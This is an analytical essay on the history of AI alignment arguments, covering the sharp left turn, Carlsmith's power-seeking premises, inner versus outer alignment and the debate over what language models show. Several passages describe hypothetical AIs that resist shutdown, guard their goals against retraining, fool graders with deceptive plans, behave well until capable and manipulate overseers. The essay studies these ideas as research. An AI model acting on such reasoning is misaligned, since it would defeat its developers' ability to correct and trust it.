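In items 21 and 22, Yudkowsky tries to explain why a wrong goal would become apparent only once the AI was dangerous. He argues that training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, which are penalized. A goal that agrees with the loss function in every test is not penalized, even if it would lead the AI to do something terrible in other situations. He also thinks that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which training can find and which works almost anywhere, while alignment has no such core.

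Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), develops this into what he calls the sharp left turn. He predicts that at some point an AI will start to work very well in fields far beyond its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but its alignment won't carry over. This could happen without the AI rewriting its own code, just as humans far surpassed chimpanzees without understanding their own brains well enough to improve them.

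He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games. It teaches them to follow goals described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. They also answer moral questions well, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one of the AIs becomes much more capable. Its training not to fool itself still works, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but its training to let people switch it off fails, because being switched off interferes with nearly any goal.

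Soares compares good reasoning to a well that many different kinds of training will push an AI into. Good reasoning leaves the AI's goal open, and nothing comparable pulls that goal towards what people want. He thinks it is harder to work out how to aim an AGI at any goal than to choose the goal. Bostrom's chapter on perverse instantiation had emphasized the choice, describing programmers who could give the AI a goal but chose it badly.

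Soares expects AIs to look well behaved until the turn, so their good behavior before then would be little evidence against his view. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and perhaps also seeing AIs pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn, though he can't say in advance which thresholds. He admits that most of the warning he expects is evidence people already have, and calls this inconvenient. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, posted that July, he complains that current research largely neglects the problem.

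In his essay, Pope mainly argues against the prediction of a sudden jump. He estimates that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. When most animals die, everything those updates achieved is lost, but humans preserved some of it through culture. By his figures, even if only one part in ten thousand survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

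Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to remove. To repeat the human jump, they would have to build a learner whose objective didn't mention human values, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the process that created it, and leave it unsupervised. Researchers had tried putting one learning process inside another, but in his example the inner process used only 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one. Later work got about the same results with almost none of that computing power.

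Readers of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* later asked whether training models to reason at length before they answer had brought those conditions back. One reader replied that developers can train a model on the reasoning itself, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also keeps what it has learned about human values from one problem to the next. These differences are real, but they would matter less if developers left the reasoning unsupervised and rewarded only the answers.

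Pope doesn't rule out fast progress. AIs might speed up AI research or gather their own training data, and he considers the second riskier because it could gradually lead an AI away from human values. But he expects alignment methods to keep working after most such advances. He names eight methods and eleven recent technical improvements, and predicts that no pair of them would conflict badly. This is good evidence about improvements in how developers train models, but weaker evidence about Soares's case, in which the method stays the same and the AI becomes clever enough to see new options.

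Turner questions whether alignment has any inherent tendency to fail as capabilities grow. Suppose an AI comes to care about bananas early in its training. As it gets more intelligent, it will see that losing this goal would mean fewer bananas, so it will try to guide its further training to preserve the goal. If it turns out to have wanted fruit in general all along, the developers never gave it the goal they thought they had. Turner doesn't claim that the argument is conclusive.

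Turner's argument is a strong reply to the idea that greater intelligence would corrupt a good goal. But it also implies that an AI would protect a bad goal, so the outcome depends on which goal the AI has when it becomes able to protect it. Soares could also answer that OpenMind gave its AIs a habit of accepting shutdown rather than a goal of doing so, and Turner's argument doesn't show that an AI would protect a habit.

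Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, compares the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment with the opposite claim. He traces part of the disagreement to different expectations about how autonomous AIs will be and how closely people will supervise them, and he ends up mostly pessimistic. Christiano's objection also centres on supervision. Christiano sees no reason for developers to train a weak AI and then trust its alignment to carry over to a vastly stronger one, since they can keep training it as it gradually becomes more intelligent. He calls Yudkowsky's reasoning about generalisation roughly right on many points but too sloppy to support conclusions several steps away.

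Continued training would help with a goal that produces visible mistakes. It would help less with an AI that behaves well to protect its goal. Yudkowsky expects this to be among the problems that appear late. Christiano replies that it seems possible to study this kind of deception in advance. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but says they can learn something from earlier failures.

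The two also disagree about timing. Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion that training an AI to imitate human thought would, in the limit, produce a powerful mesa-optimizer that works out how to imitate people. Christiano answered that the important question is whether a misaligned mesa-optimizer appears before or after AI becomes superhuman, and that he had seen little argument either way. He thinks there is "a good chance" that powerful AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, but he objects that Yudkowsky's confidence in this outcome goes well beyond the arguments in the list.

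## 2021 to 2022: stating the argument without the outer and inner split

An AI with the wrong goal is just as dangerous whether its developers rewarded the wrong thing or rewarded the right thing and got a different goal anyway. If someone can support the goal-conflict premise without distinguishing these cases, the conclusion doesn't depend on inner misalignment as a separate kind of failure. Several writers tried to support the premise this way in 2021 and 2022, around the time Yudkowsky was listing the two failures under separate numbered items.

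### Six premises about power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) breaks the danger into six claims about the years up to 2070. The claims concern AI systems that make plans and carry them out, understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power today, such as science or persuasion.

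1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
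5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each of the six premises a probability conditional on the ones before it, then multiplies them to get the chance of catastrophe. His estimate was about 5% in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10% a year later.

The third and fourth premises replace the goal-conflict premise but are weaker. Bostrom's argument required the first superintelligence to have goals that conflict with human interests, while Carlsmith's requires only some of the deployed systems to have such goals. In his third premise, Carlsmith compares two levels of difficulty without saying that most systems will turn out badly.

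He defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes specifically from problems with a system's objectives. A trading system that loses money by misjudging a share price isn't misaligned, because it had the intended objective of making money. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation.

Let $V$ again be what the developers want, $R$ the training objective and $M$ the goal the trained system pursues. The definition concerns a conflict between $M$ and $V$, not $R$, so it applies equally whether the error arose between $V$ and $R$ or between $R$ and $M$. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to separate problems with objectives from other problems. He says that, if necessary, he could stop talking about alignment and discuss only unintended behaviour.

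He calls a system fully aligned if it wouldn't misbehave in this way on any physically possible input, and practically aligned if it doesn't on the inputs it actually receives. The red-seeking agent is practically aligned as long as every door it encounters is red and nothing else is. Developers can therefore also stay safe by controlling what the system encounters, though that gets harder when a capable system's own actions change its surroundings.

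Most misalignment wouldn't threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power only to town A when it should also supply town B. People in town B may suffer, but the system isn't trying to gain power over anyone. He argues that wrong goals can be dangerous because power is useful for nearly any objective, but he treats this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false. For example, training might teach systems to skip plans that involve seizing power even when their goals are wrong in other ways.

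Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges this step. He takes his wording from Carlsmith's 2025 version of the argument, which keeps the same definition of misaligned behaviour but has a third premise that simply compares aligned systems with misaligned ones. Thorstad points out that if misalignment means having an undesirable goal, an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. It would be no surprise if developers built systems misaligned to that degree, but this wouldn't support a prediction of catastrophe.

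The prediction requires a much stronger assumption, such as that an AI would care far too little about whether it disempowers people. Thorstad compares this with his own attitude to money. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Leaving out the cause of misalignment makes the argument simpler, but it still has to show how bad the resulting goals would be.

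### Two causes under one heading

Carlsmith's report does include the outer and inner problems, as two reasons why objectives are hard to control. He calls the first "problems with proxies". Developers give a system an objective that usually correlates with what they want, but the system breaks the correlation by pursuing that objective. He counts human ratings, instructions in English and objectives written in code as possible proxies.

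The second, "problems with search", affects methods that try out many systems and keep those that score well. Even if the score captures exactly what the developers want, the selected systems may have other motives. Carlsmith draws here on the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, but says he doesn't assume their specific setup.

One of his examples comes from an artificial evolution experiment by Ackley and Littman, which he knew only from a later book. Their simulated creatures could hide from predators in trees, and they became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave. The example is weaker than it looks because, if selection counted only offspring, starving after the last chance to reproduce did not reduce a creature's fitness. The red-door maze is a clearer example because the agent there gives up reward it could have had.

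According to Carlsmith, how often search will produce the wrong motives is an open empirical question. He gives reasons to expect it, including that simple proxies may be easier to learn. He also gives one reason not to, which is that the systems that perform best may be those that care about the criterion for its own sake. He warns against tying the problem to any one method. Developers might one day set a system's goals by editing its weights, and they would still face the challenge of giving it goals that don't lead it to seek power.

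His third premise therefore depends only on the combined chance of failure, $p+(1-p)q$ in the earlier formula, and not on how much of it comes from a wrong objective and how much from training that instils a different one. So his argument can still hold if only one of these causes occurs, provided it is common enough.

Carlsmith also says in a footnote that arguments about AI risk have shifted somewhat over time, but that the basic idea has stayed much the same for him. In his summary, highly capable AI agents would wield great power, and if something is wrong with their goals, they may by default have reasons to take control away from people. That is a fair summary of what Bostrom and Ngo share, but the arguments for expecting something to be wrong with the agents' goals changed between 2014 and 2020.

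### A chisel and a statue

Carlsmith set the split aside, but Turner (2022) argued against it in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. Turner treats the split as a three-step plan: developers capture what they want in a loss function, train an AI with that function, and get the AI to care only about optimising it. He thinks the first and last steps are extremely hard and that the plan is unnecessary.

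Suppose developers want diamonds and build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. For a plan $x$, let $D(x)$ be the true number and $e(x)$ the grader's error, so that the estimate is

$$G(x)=D(x)+e(x).$$

An AI that has perfectly adopted this objective looks for the plan with the highest $G$, so it has as much reason to find a plan that fools the grader as one that makes diamonds. If an honest plan would yield a thousand diamonds and a deceptive one would yield none but persuade the grader to expect a million, it picks the deceptive one. Turner is 95% confident that any such grader would have weaknesses of this kind that a superintelligence could find. He concludes that developers should want an AI that cares about diamonds, and that building one that cares about evaluations of diamonds would be a mistake even if training went exactly as planned.

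Turner's alternative starts from the fact that rewards change the network during training. If developers reward an agent for putting away trash, the update strengthens whatever computations led it to do that, and those computations may have been about trash and bins rather than reward. Turner had argued in an earlier essay that agents trained this way probably won't make reward their main goal. An agent that cares about putting away trash might understand that it could press its own reward button, but it would also see that pressing it would make it care about buttons instead, and less trash would get put away.

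This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's 2014 account, in which a reinforcement learner's final goal is always to maximise reward. But Turner made his argument for only one family of learning algorithms, and he has since accepted that a model first trained on large amounts of text might already have thoughts about reward, which further training could strengthen.

Turner compares the loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws, but the treat doesn't misstate the trainer's goal. Turner still accepts that it's reasonable to reward a chess program just for winning, since the rules define a win exactly. Shah compares the usual view, that training optimises a network for reward, to Newtonian mechanics, and Turner's view to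 quantum mechanics, because Turner's view describes training more accurately but is harder to reason with.

His other argument is based on human behaviour. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to trigger the reward signals in his brain, although those signals helped to form his loyalty. Turner contrasts him with a woman who had an electrode implanted in her brain to relieve chronic pain and could adjust the current herself. She found the stimulation so pleasurable that over two years she neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust it. Bostrom had imagined electrodes as a perfect but horrifying way to satisfy a stated goal. Turner takes the woman's case to show how badly things go when a person does optimise the brain's reward, and why it is fortunate that most people don't.

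Turner infers that good values have only ever come from what the old vocabulary calls inner alignment failures, so developers who try to eliminate such failures are ruling out the one method known to work. This argument is somewhat circular, because people judge values by the ones they have, so almost any process that had formed them would count as a success. He claims only about one bit of evidence from the comparison, which would double the odds against the split being a useful way to approach alignment.

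Some of the people who had used the split also doubted it. In an interview that Turner quotes, Christiano says he doesn't think one can look at a system and label one part outer alignment and another part inner alignment. He mostly uses the terms for a two-step strategy. Turner also quotes Hubinger, who thinks "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology" was to build in the assumption that developers should first look for an aligned loss function and then aim for a model that optimises it.

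Hubinger now uses a looser standard, which Turner tests with an example. A person watches an agent through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it seems to reach a gold coin. The agent could fool the person with a convincing video, so the reward isn't safe to maximise. But if training happens to produce an agent that simply wants gold coins, this weakness doesn't matter. Turner wrote a reply on Hubinger's behalf, which Hubinger accepted as reasonable. The reply was that this is technically true, but in practice developers would need better rewards to rule out an agent that also wants silver coins, or one that deceives them. They still disagree about how much the quality of the reward affects which goal emerges.

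Turner's criticism is strongest against the split as a plan for building safe AI. It is weaker against the prediction that training on the right objective may still produce the wrong goal, because Turner agrees that developers can't yet control how training shapes an AI's values, which he calls the bottleneck. But he also rejects one reason for pessimism. Bostrom's argument implies that an AI rewarded for making people smile would paralyse their faces into smiles, whereas Turner thinks it is unclear what such an AI would come to want, and that it might end up caring about people.

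He also expects AIs to acquire many values, as people do. An AI that cared about both people and paperclips might protect people and also make paperclips. On this view, some of an AI's goals could be wrong without disaster, although he thinks people would get nothing if the AI's concern for them fell below some level.

### Which goals go along with reward

Ngo's *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, first published in August 2022, starts from a concrete training process. A single large network learns to predict its next observation and learns by reinforcement to act on many tasks through ordinary computer interfaces. Its rewards come partly from people and partly from automatic checks. Ngo defines a system's goals as the outcomes it consistently represents as valuable and uses to choose actions. The representation may be implicit in the weights, so researchers can say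 that the system has a goal without finding an explicit search procedure. He mentions "mesa-optimizer" once, in a footnote, and otherwise avoids the term for simplicity.

He expects training to reinforce any goals that correlate with reward across many tasks, and he divides these into three kinds. The first, such as honesty and obedience, are goals the developers meant to reward. The second, such as giving answers that sound plausible, reflect consistent faults in supervision. The third, such as making money, are useful almost anywhere. In the older terms, the second kind comes mainly from outer misalignment and the third from inner misalignment, but he explains both the same way. A footnote gives the older terms, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

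Ngo thinks the intended goals will mostly govern behaviour at first, because people will notice and penalise the exceptions. This changes once a system understands how people train it. A system that wants to please its supervisors honestly will pass up rewards it could get by misleading them, whereas one that seeks reward will take them. A system with some other long-term goal may also seek high reward, to avoid being changed or to win people's trust.

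This step depends on supervisors making mistakes. If they wrongly reward deception in a fraction $m$ of cases, and exploiting such a case earns an extra $g$, the reward-seeking system earns $mg$ more per case on average. With perfect supervision, $m$ is zero and the two systems earn the same reward, so training does not select against the deceptive one. Bad rewards therefore explain why training would favor a wrong goal, but such a goal could survive even with good rewards, which is the older inner problem. Ngo can make the argument without the inner and outer labels, but the distinction is still needed to explain what better rewards would fix.

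In the last phase, systems become too capable for people to supervise, and their behaviour depends on how they extend their earlier goals to new situations. Ngo doubts that a goal of obedience will extend well. An AI could manipulate people into giving only the instructions it wants, as an adult can persuade a child to agree to something harmful. It would know that people object to this, but "obey people without manipulating them" is only one of many ways to extend the goal, and most of the others permit some manipulation. As with the wrong objectives in the 2019 paper, the number of bad possibilities is weak evidence about what training will produce.

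Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann joined as co-authors in later versions, which replace some of this story with three routes to misaligned goals, any one of which might be enough. Developers may misstate rewards in a consistent way, systems may fixate on the mechanism that delivers feedback, or rewards may happen to correlate with something else in the environment. The first version said that AGIs would "likely" pursue very undesirable goals unless people took substantial action to prevent it, while the later ones say only that AGIs *could* learn goals that conflict with human interests.

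### A narrow claim and a broad one

People have used "inner misalignment" to mean two different claims. The narrow claim is that training will produce mesa-optimizers, systems that search over options using an internal objective, and that this objective will differ from the training objective. The broad claim is that training doesn't reliably determine a system's goals, so the system may end up with goals its developers didn't choose even when they reward exactly what they want. Ngo's "target loading problem" of 2019 was already close to the broad claim.

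The broad claim can be put in a formula that has no separate terms for outer and inner failures. Let $g$ stand for a goal that a system might end up with, $R$ for the training objective and $D$ for the training data. Then

$$P(\text{conflict})=\sum_{g}P(g\mid R,D,\ldots)\;P(\text{conflict}\mid g),$$

where the dots stand for everything else that shapes the system, such as the design of the network and the order of its training. For Bostrom's reinforcement learner, the first factor is 1 when $g$ is the goal of maximising reward and 0 for every other goal. According to the broad claim, developers don't know how to concentrate that probability on a goal of their choosing. The narrow claim adds that $g$ guides an internal search.

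None of these three works depends on the narrow claim. The systems Carlsmith describes make plans, but they could do so without the structure that Hubinger and colleagues described, and the problems he raises with proxies would remain. Ngo's definition of a goal allows implicit planning, and Turner expects a collection of values that are active in different situations, without a single underlying objective.

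The broad claim is harder to give up, because without it the argument, like Bostrom's, would fail if developers chose a good objective. But it concerns only the first factor in the formula. A process that developers can't steer might produce benign goals as well as dangerous ones, so anyone who expects conflict also needs to show that the likely goals are dangerous. To show this, Ngo argues that training favours goals such as acquiring resources, and Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any goal.

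Evidence that very capable networks don't search internally would count only against the narrow claim. To refute the broad claim, developers would have to choose a goal in advance, train a system to have it, and show that the system still pursues it in situations unlike any in its training.

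## 2023 to 2026: whether language models refuted the old support and left the new one

In 2014, Bostrom's programmer had no way to define happiness for a computer. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, a user could describe the electrodes to it, ask whether they were a good way to make people happy, and expect a sensible answer. Language models learn from huge amounts of text and from people's ratings of their answers, without anyone writing them a definition of happiness.

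This made the defeat test a practical matter. If developers can now put what people want into a training objective, Bostrom's main reason to expect conflicting goals no longer holds, and the goal-conflict premise has to rest on the claim that training may instil some other goal. People disagreed about whether language models had shown that developers can write such an objective, and about whether the researchers at MIRI had ever relied on the older reason.

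### A value function that anyone can query

Matthew Barnett, who had objected in 2019 to the definition of a mesa-optimizer, argued against MIRI in October 2023. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he says that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger used to treat two tasks as hard: specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and getting an AI to care about maximising that function. Barnett thinks GPT-4 shows that the first task is easier than they had suggested, so they should now expect alignment to be somewhat easier too.

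Developers can read GPT-4's judgements about human values, and Barnett expects that they will soon be able to describe an outcome to a model of this kind, ask how good it is, and use the answer as a score. Understanding alone would not allow this, because an AI might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or keep quiet. Barnett therefore doesn't accuse the people he criticizes of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

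In the earlier notation, the programmers needed a function $U$ that agreed with $V$, their own standard. Barnett proposes a program of a few lines that passes a description of the outcome $x$ to a language model and returns the model's rating as $U(x)$. A program that refers to human values can be this short even if the values themselves are as complicated as Yudkowsky always said.

Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that the first task is finished. In the discussion below *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he says that the inner problem hasn't been solved and seems to be the hard part. He also warns that a score no better than human judgement might fail in strange ways if an AI optimised it to the extreme. Even so, he thinks this general strategy has a more than 50% chance of working to his satisfaction.

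His point about extremes matters for Bostrom's argument because Bostrom's AI picks the highest-scoring outcome out of everything it can bring about. A model that rates outcomes sensibly would give low scores to the electrodes and the paralysed smiles, but some of the outcomes open to the AI will be unlike anything the model has learned to judge. Turner's diamond grader has the same weakness, since a clever enough plan could fool it. Language models therefore do more to solve the problem in Bostrom's chapter 12, where the programmer can't express happiness at all, than the one in chapter 8, where the programmer expresses it imperfectly and the AI exploits the flaw.

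A year later, Barnett wrote that he had been careless with his language and restated one of his main ideas. Around 2015, he says, many people expected developers to give a general AI a goal and the AI to follow it rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Language models usually do what their users mean. This argument applies more broadly than the one about a function, because a system that does what people mean has ended up with roughly the right behaviour, whatever its training objective was. Its success is therefore some evidence against both outer and inner failure.

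In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might be lying about its motives, or might predict human morality without caring about it. But he finds it more plausible that alignment generalises well, as many other properties of trained models do. He adds that this doesn't immediately imply that smarter-than-human AI will be easy to align.

### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought, at any time since 1996, that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said it is much harder to get something into an AI's preferences than into its predictions. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of that detail has to end up in the preferences.

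Barnett's short program seems to get around this because it needs to contain very little detail. One reply compared it to a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good, which would also be short but wouldn't be progress on alignment. Other readers thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision at hand, whereas developers could build a language model into the system that makes the decision. They have a point, but improving the adviser still doesn't give the system a reason to take the advice.

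Bensinger repeated the argument from item 21 of Yudkowsky's 2022 list, that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. A reader answered that developers choose the loss function, so they can make it penalize bad conduct as heavily as they like. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, the reader argued, training penalizes bad conduct as much as a false belief.

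Bensinger replied with the example of an AI whose developers want it to maximise diamonds. Suppose it actually wants to calculate digits of pi, and believes that producing diamonds is the best way to get the chance. It then behaves just like an AI that wants diamonds, so training has nothing to correct. The reader disagreed, arguing that feedback becomes more detailed as training goes on and that a system won't acquire long-range schemes that nothing in its training rewards.

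The AI that wants digits of pi has to consider its developers' wishes as an extra step toward its goal, and Bensinger gives no reason in the example to think that training would often produce such a system. The reader's reply is relevant to how often this would happen, and how convincing the reply is depends on how much training already rewards planning ahead.

Yudkowsky called language models a small reason for optimism, because sentences people can read might become central to how an AI thinks. But he saw the rise of deep learning as a whole as a huge reason for pessimism, because nobody understands what goes on inside the networks. He wouldn't put a model's predictions of moral talk in charge of a superintelligence anyway. He would rather instil something like corrigibility, which he says isn't in the training data because people don't have that value. A reader objected that people do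 write about corrigibility, and that much of it amounts to continuing to do what certain people ask.

Barnett asked for a prediction of something people can do that models wouldn't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares predicted that a model trained only on data up to 1990, if asked what superintelligent machines should do, wouldn't come up with anything like Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, in which an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He added that this was only tangentially a test of the ability in question.

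It would be an odd test of ordinary human values, since hardly anyone alive in 1990 would have passed it. But it helps explain why the two sides misunderstood each other. Barnett meant the judgements ordinary people make when someone describes an outcome to them. Soares meant a target that would still be good after a superintelligence had optimised for it with all its power. GPT-4 is much better evidence about those judgements than about such a target.

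### What they had written before

Both sides appealed to what MIRI's writers had said before language models existed, and the older texts give each of them something.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever outcome its user specifies likely. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body through the air. He could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality.

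In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says people misrepresent the essay as a claim about what AIs can't understand. He says it is about how complicated human values are, and so how much a superintelligence would have to want. He is right that the essay makes no prediction about an AI's understanding, since the Outcome Pump has no mind and doesn't take instructions in English. But the Pump also pursues exactly the function its user enters, so the story contains only an outer failure.

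*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a MIRI paper from about 2012, supports Barnett more directly. It says its argument is about a future AI whose goals take the form of a utility function over states of the world. A footnote excludes the reinforcement learners of the time, saying their only goal is to maximise reward. For an AI with such a utility function, developers mainly have to worry about the function's content.

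MIRI's defenders often cite an essay that Bensinger wrote in 2013 about a genie that knows what its master meant but doesn't care. The essay shows that MIRI expected a superintelligence to understand people. But Barnett points out that this genie doesn't care because its programmers wrote its utility function before it was intelligent, when they understood human values poorly, and it faithfully pursues what they wrote. It couldn't help them write a better function because it didn't exist yet.

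The same essay contains an early form of the "reality bites back" argument. Bensinger wrote that it is easy to reward a machine for becoming smarter but hard to reward it for giving increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. He wrote this before GPT-4 existed, so he didn't invent the argument to explain that model away.

In a 2017 talk, Soares used an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Barnett takes this as a plain case of misstating the goal. One commenter in the discussion replied that the example was meant to show how hard it is to turn even small tasks into a goal that is safe to maximise, and was never about a failure to understand language. But that is still a difficulty with the objective, so the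 reply does little to weaken Barnett's reading.

Elsewhere in the talk, Soares named two critical tasks: designing a good way for the AI to learn values, and making sure the part of the AI that searches for actions is correctly connected to the resulting objective. The second is close to the inner problem. MIRI's technical agenda, in the 2017 version that Barnett quotes, likewise says that developers must deliberately construct an AI to pursue the intended goals, citing chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*. It adds in the next paragraph that writing those goals out in full is implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks.

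Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "care". Let $V$ again be what the developers want and $R$ the objective they use. In most of the older texts, the AI cares about $R$, which the developers got wrong, and so it doesn't care about $V$. In the newer argument, it may not care about $R$ either. MIRI's writers are right that they always described getting an AI to care as the hard part. But the reason they usually gave for its not caring was a mistake in $R$, and language models weaken that reason.

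Bensinger came close to granting this. He wrote that, in retrospect, MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment, though he thought it hadn't been necessary for explaining corrigibility. He also conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to be as good at language as GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early. His 2015 reply to Davis had depended partly on timing, and on that point Davis was closer to right.

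### What Bostrom's AI understands, and when

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the finished AI may know what its programmers meant. *Varieties of Doom*, a 2025 essay by John David Pressman, set off a dispute over what this implies. Pressman wrote that, contrary to Bostrom, AIs will probably understand what we mean by the goals we give them, and will do so before they are superintelligent. As evidence of Bostrom's view, he quoted the passage in which the AI understands that nobody wanted the electrodes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, couldn't see how this passage showed that Bostrom thought the AI wouldn't understand, since the AI in it does.

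Pressman explained that he meant understanding at the moment developers set the goal. Bostrom expects their definition of happiness to be wrong by default. If the AI had a good representation of happiness while they could still choose its goal, they would use that representation, and the definition wouldn't be wrong. So Bostrom must have expected no such representation until the AI was too powerful to correct.

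Another reader found a gap in this. Developers might have a fairly weak AI that understands happiness but be unable to find the concept in its weights or train another system to pursue it. Their definition would then be wrong even though a good representation existed. This fits Bostrom's term for the difficulty, "value loading", which refers to giving an AI values rather than getting it to understand them.

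Habryka is right about the sentence, and Pressman is mostly right about the book. Bostrom's programmer has only mathematical operators and memory addresses to work with, a restriction that makes no sense if a machine that already represents happiness is available. Bostrom doesn't discuss a weak AI that understands people well, so it is harder to say whether he thought such a machine would have helped. His next book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), doesn't settle this either, because it assumes that humanity came through the development of advanced AI safely and discusses what people would then live for.

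Pressman later said more clearly that developers can have good representations of concepts like happiness from the start of the training that sets the goal. One reader said this is possible because developers first train a network to model the world, then add its conduct as a thin layer on top. Bostrom had assumed roughly the reverse order, in which a system has a goal before it understands much. Pressman says that simple reinforcement learning against a language model's judgements will definitely give bad results, but that a problem nobody could solve even in principle is now "merely tricky".

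### Good behaviour before the turn

Another reply to Barnett was that language models do what people want, but that Bostrom had predicted this. On page 117, Bostrom imagines decades in which smarter cars and robots cause fewer accidents and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general AI, which also behaves well, and release it just before it turns on them.

Barnett answered that this would fit language models only if they were pretending to be helpful while planning to take over, and he saw no sign of that. His opponent pointed to the other case in the same chapter, in which an AI honestly pleases its sponsor until it is clever enough to think of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. He suggested that GPT-4 might be similar, with values slightly wrong in ways that would matter only if it became far more capable. Barnett agreed that this was plausible,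 but said that people should still become more optimistic because the more familiar version of the story didn't fit language models.

Barnett and his opponent both thought it fortunate that AI had acquired broad knowledge of the world before it could do much on its own. They thought researchers would have longer to study how networks work, could use weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and could read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Barnett's opponent said that this and other developments had repeatedly made him more hopeful about the technical problem, but he still put the chance of disaster above one half, partly because he expected powerful AI sooner and thought companies were racing towards it.

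Obedience in a weak system is poor evidence against the sponsor story, because such a system would obey whether its goal was right or slightly wrong. It is better evidence against the story of a literal-minded machine that floods the room at the first instruction, since we would have seen that behavior by now. The strongest evidence against the old support is that language models can also judge outcomes well enough for developers to write a better objective.

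The earlier formula for the chance of a wrong goal, $p+(1-p)q$, shows how this affects the argument. In the formula, $p$ is the chance that the objective is wrong, and $q$ is the chance that training instils a different goal even when the objective is right.

Suppose someone began with $p=0.9$ and $q=0.5$, then lowered $p$ to 0.3 because of GPT-4. The chance of a wrong goal falls from 95% to 65%. If they also take the good behaviour of language models as evidence about how training shapes goals, and lower $q$ to 0.2, the chance falls to 44%.

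In the first case, a wrong goal is still more likely than not, and more than half of that chance now comes from $q$. In the second, it is less likely than not. The argument can therefore survive the loss of much of its old support, but only if people have a separate reason to think $q$ is high. They can't borrow one from Bostrom's programmer, whose difficulties were all with the objective. (They also still need a reason to think a wrong goal would be bad enough to cause serious conflict.)

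### The newer support moves to the front

Yudkowsky and Soares make that support central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. They describe modern AIs as grown rather than crafted, and argue that developers who train a system for one thing get a system that wants something else. Their argument is meant to hold even when a developer rewards exactly the right behaviour, a case Bostrom's main argument couldn't cover.

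They again rely on human evolution, this time with the example of people who buy sweeteners with almost no calories. This is a better example than the ice cream in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, because ice cream does supply the calories that the taste for sweetness evolved to find. As evidence about AI, however, the sweetener example has the same limits, and Pope's objections fully apply to it.

Training may also favour simple goals, which could mean the simple goal developers intended or, as the 2019 paper warned, a wrong one. That is too little to justify putting "everyone dies" in a book title unless something else raises $q$ substantially.

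### A refinement or a retreat

Some readers of Barnett's essay thought that MIRI had shifted its argument to a claim that was easier to defend. One said that people who have been wrong for long enough don't deserve attention until they explain what they got wrong. Another said, more gently, that nearly everyone in the field had changed their mind between about 2007 and 2023 about whether anyone could safely get human values into a convenient form, and that some had forgotten doing so.

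The dates are evidence against the claim that people fell back on the inner problem because of GPT-4. Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019, Ngo in 2020 and Yudkowsky in 2022, all before GPT-4 came out, and their reasons didn't depend on how well a machine could talk about ethics.

The emphasis did change, which made part of the argument easier to test. The claim that people will fail to say what they want is hard to refute, because a critic can always look for one more forgotten detail. But researchers can train and examine networks, even small ones, to test the claim that training on a good objective may produce a different goal.

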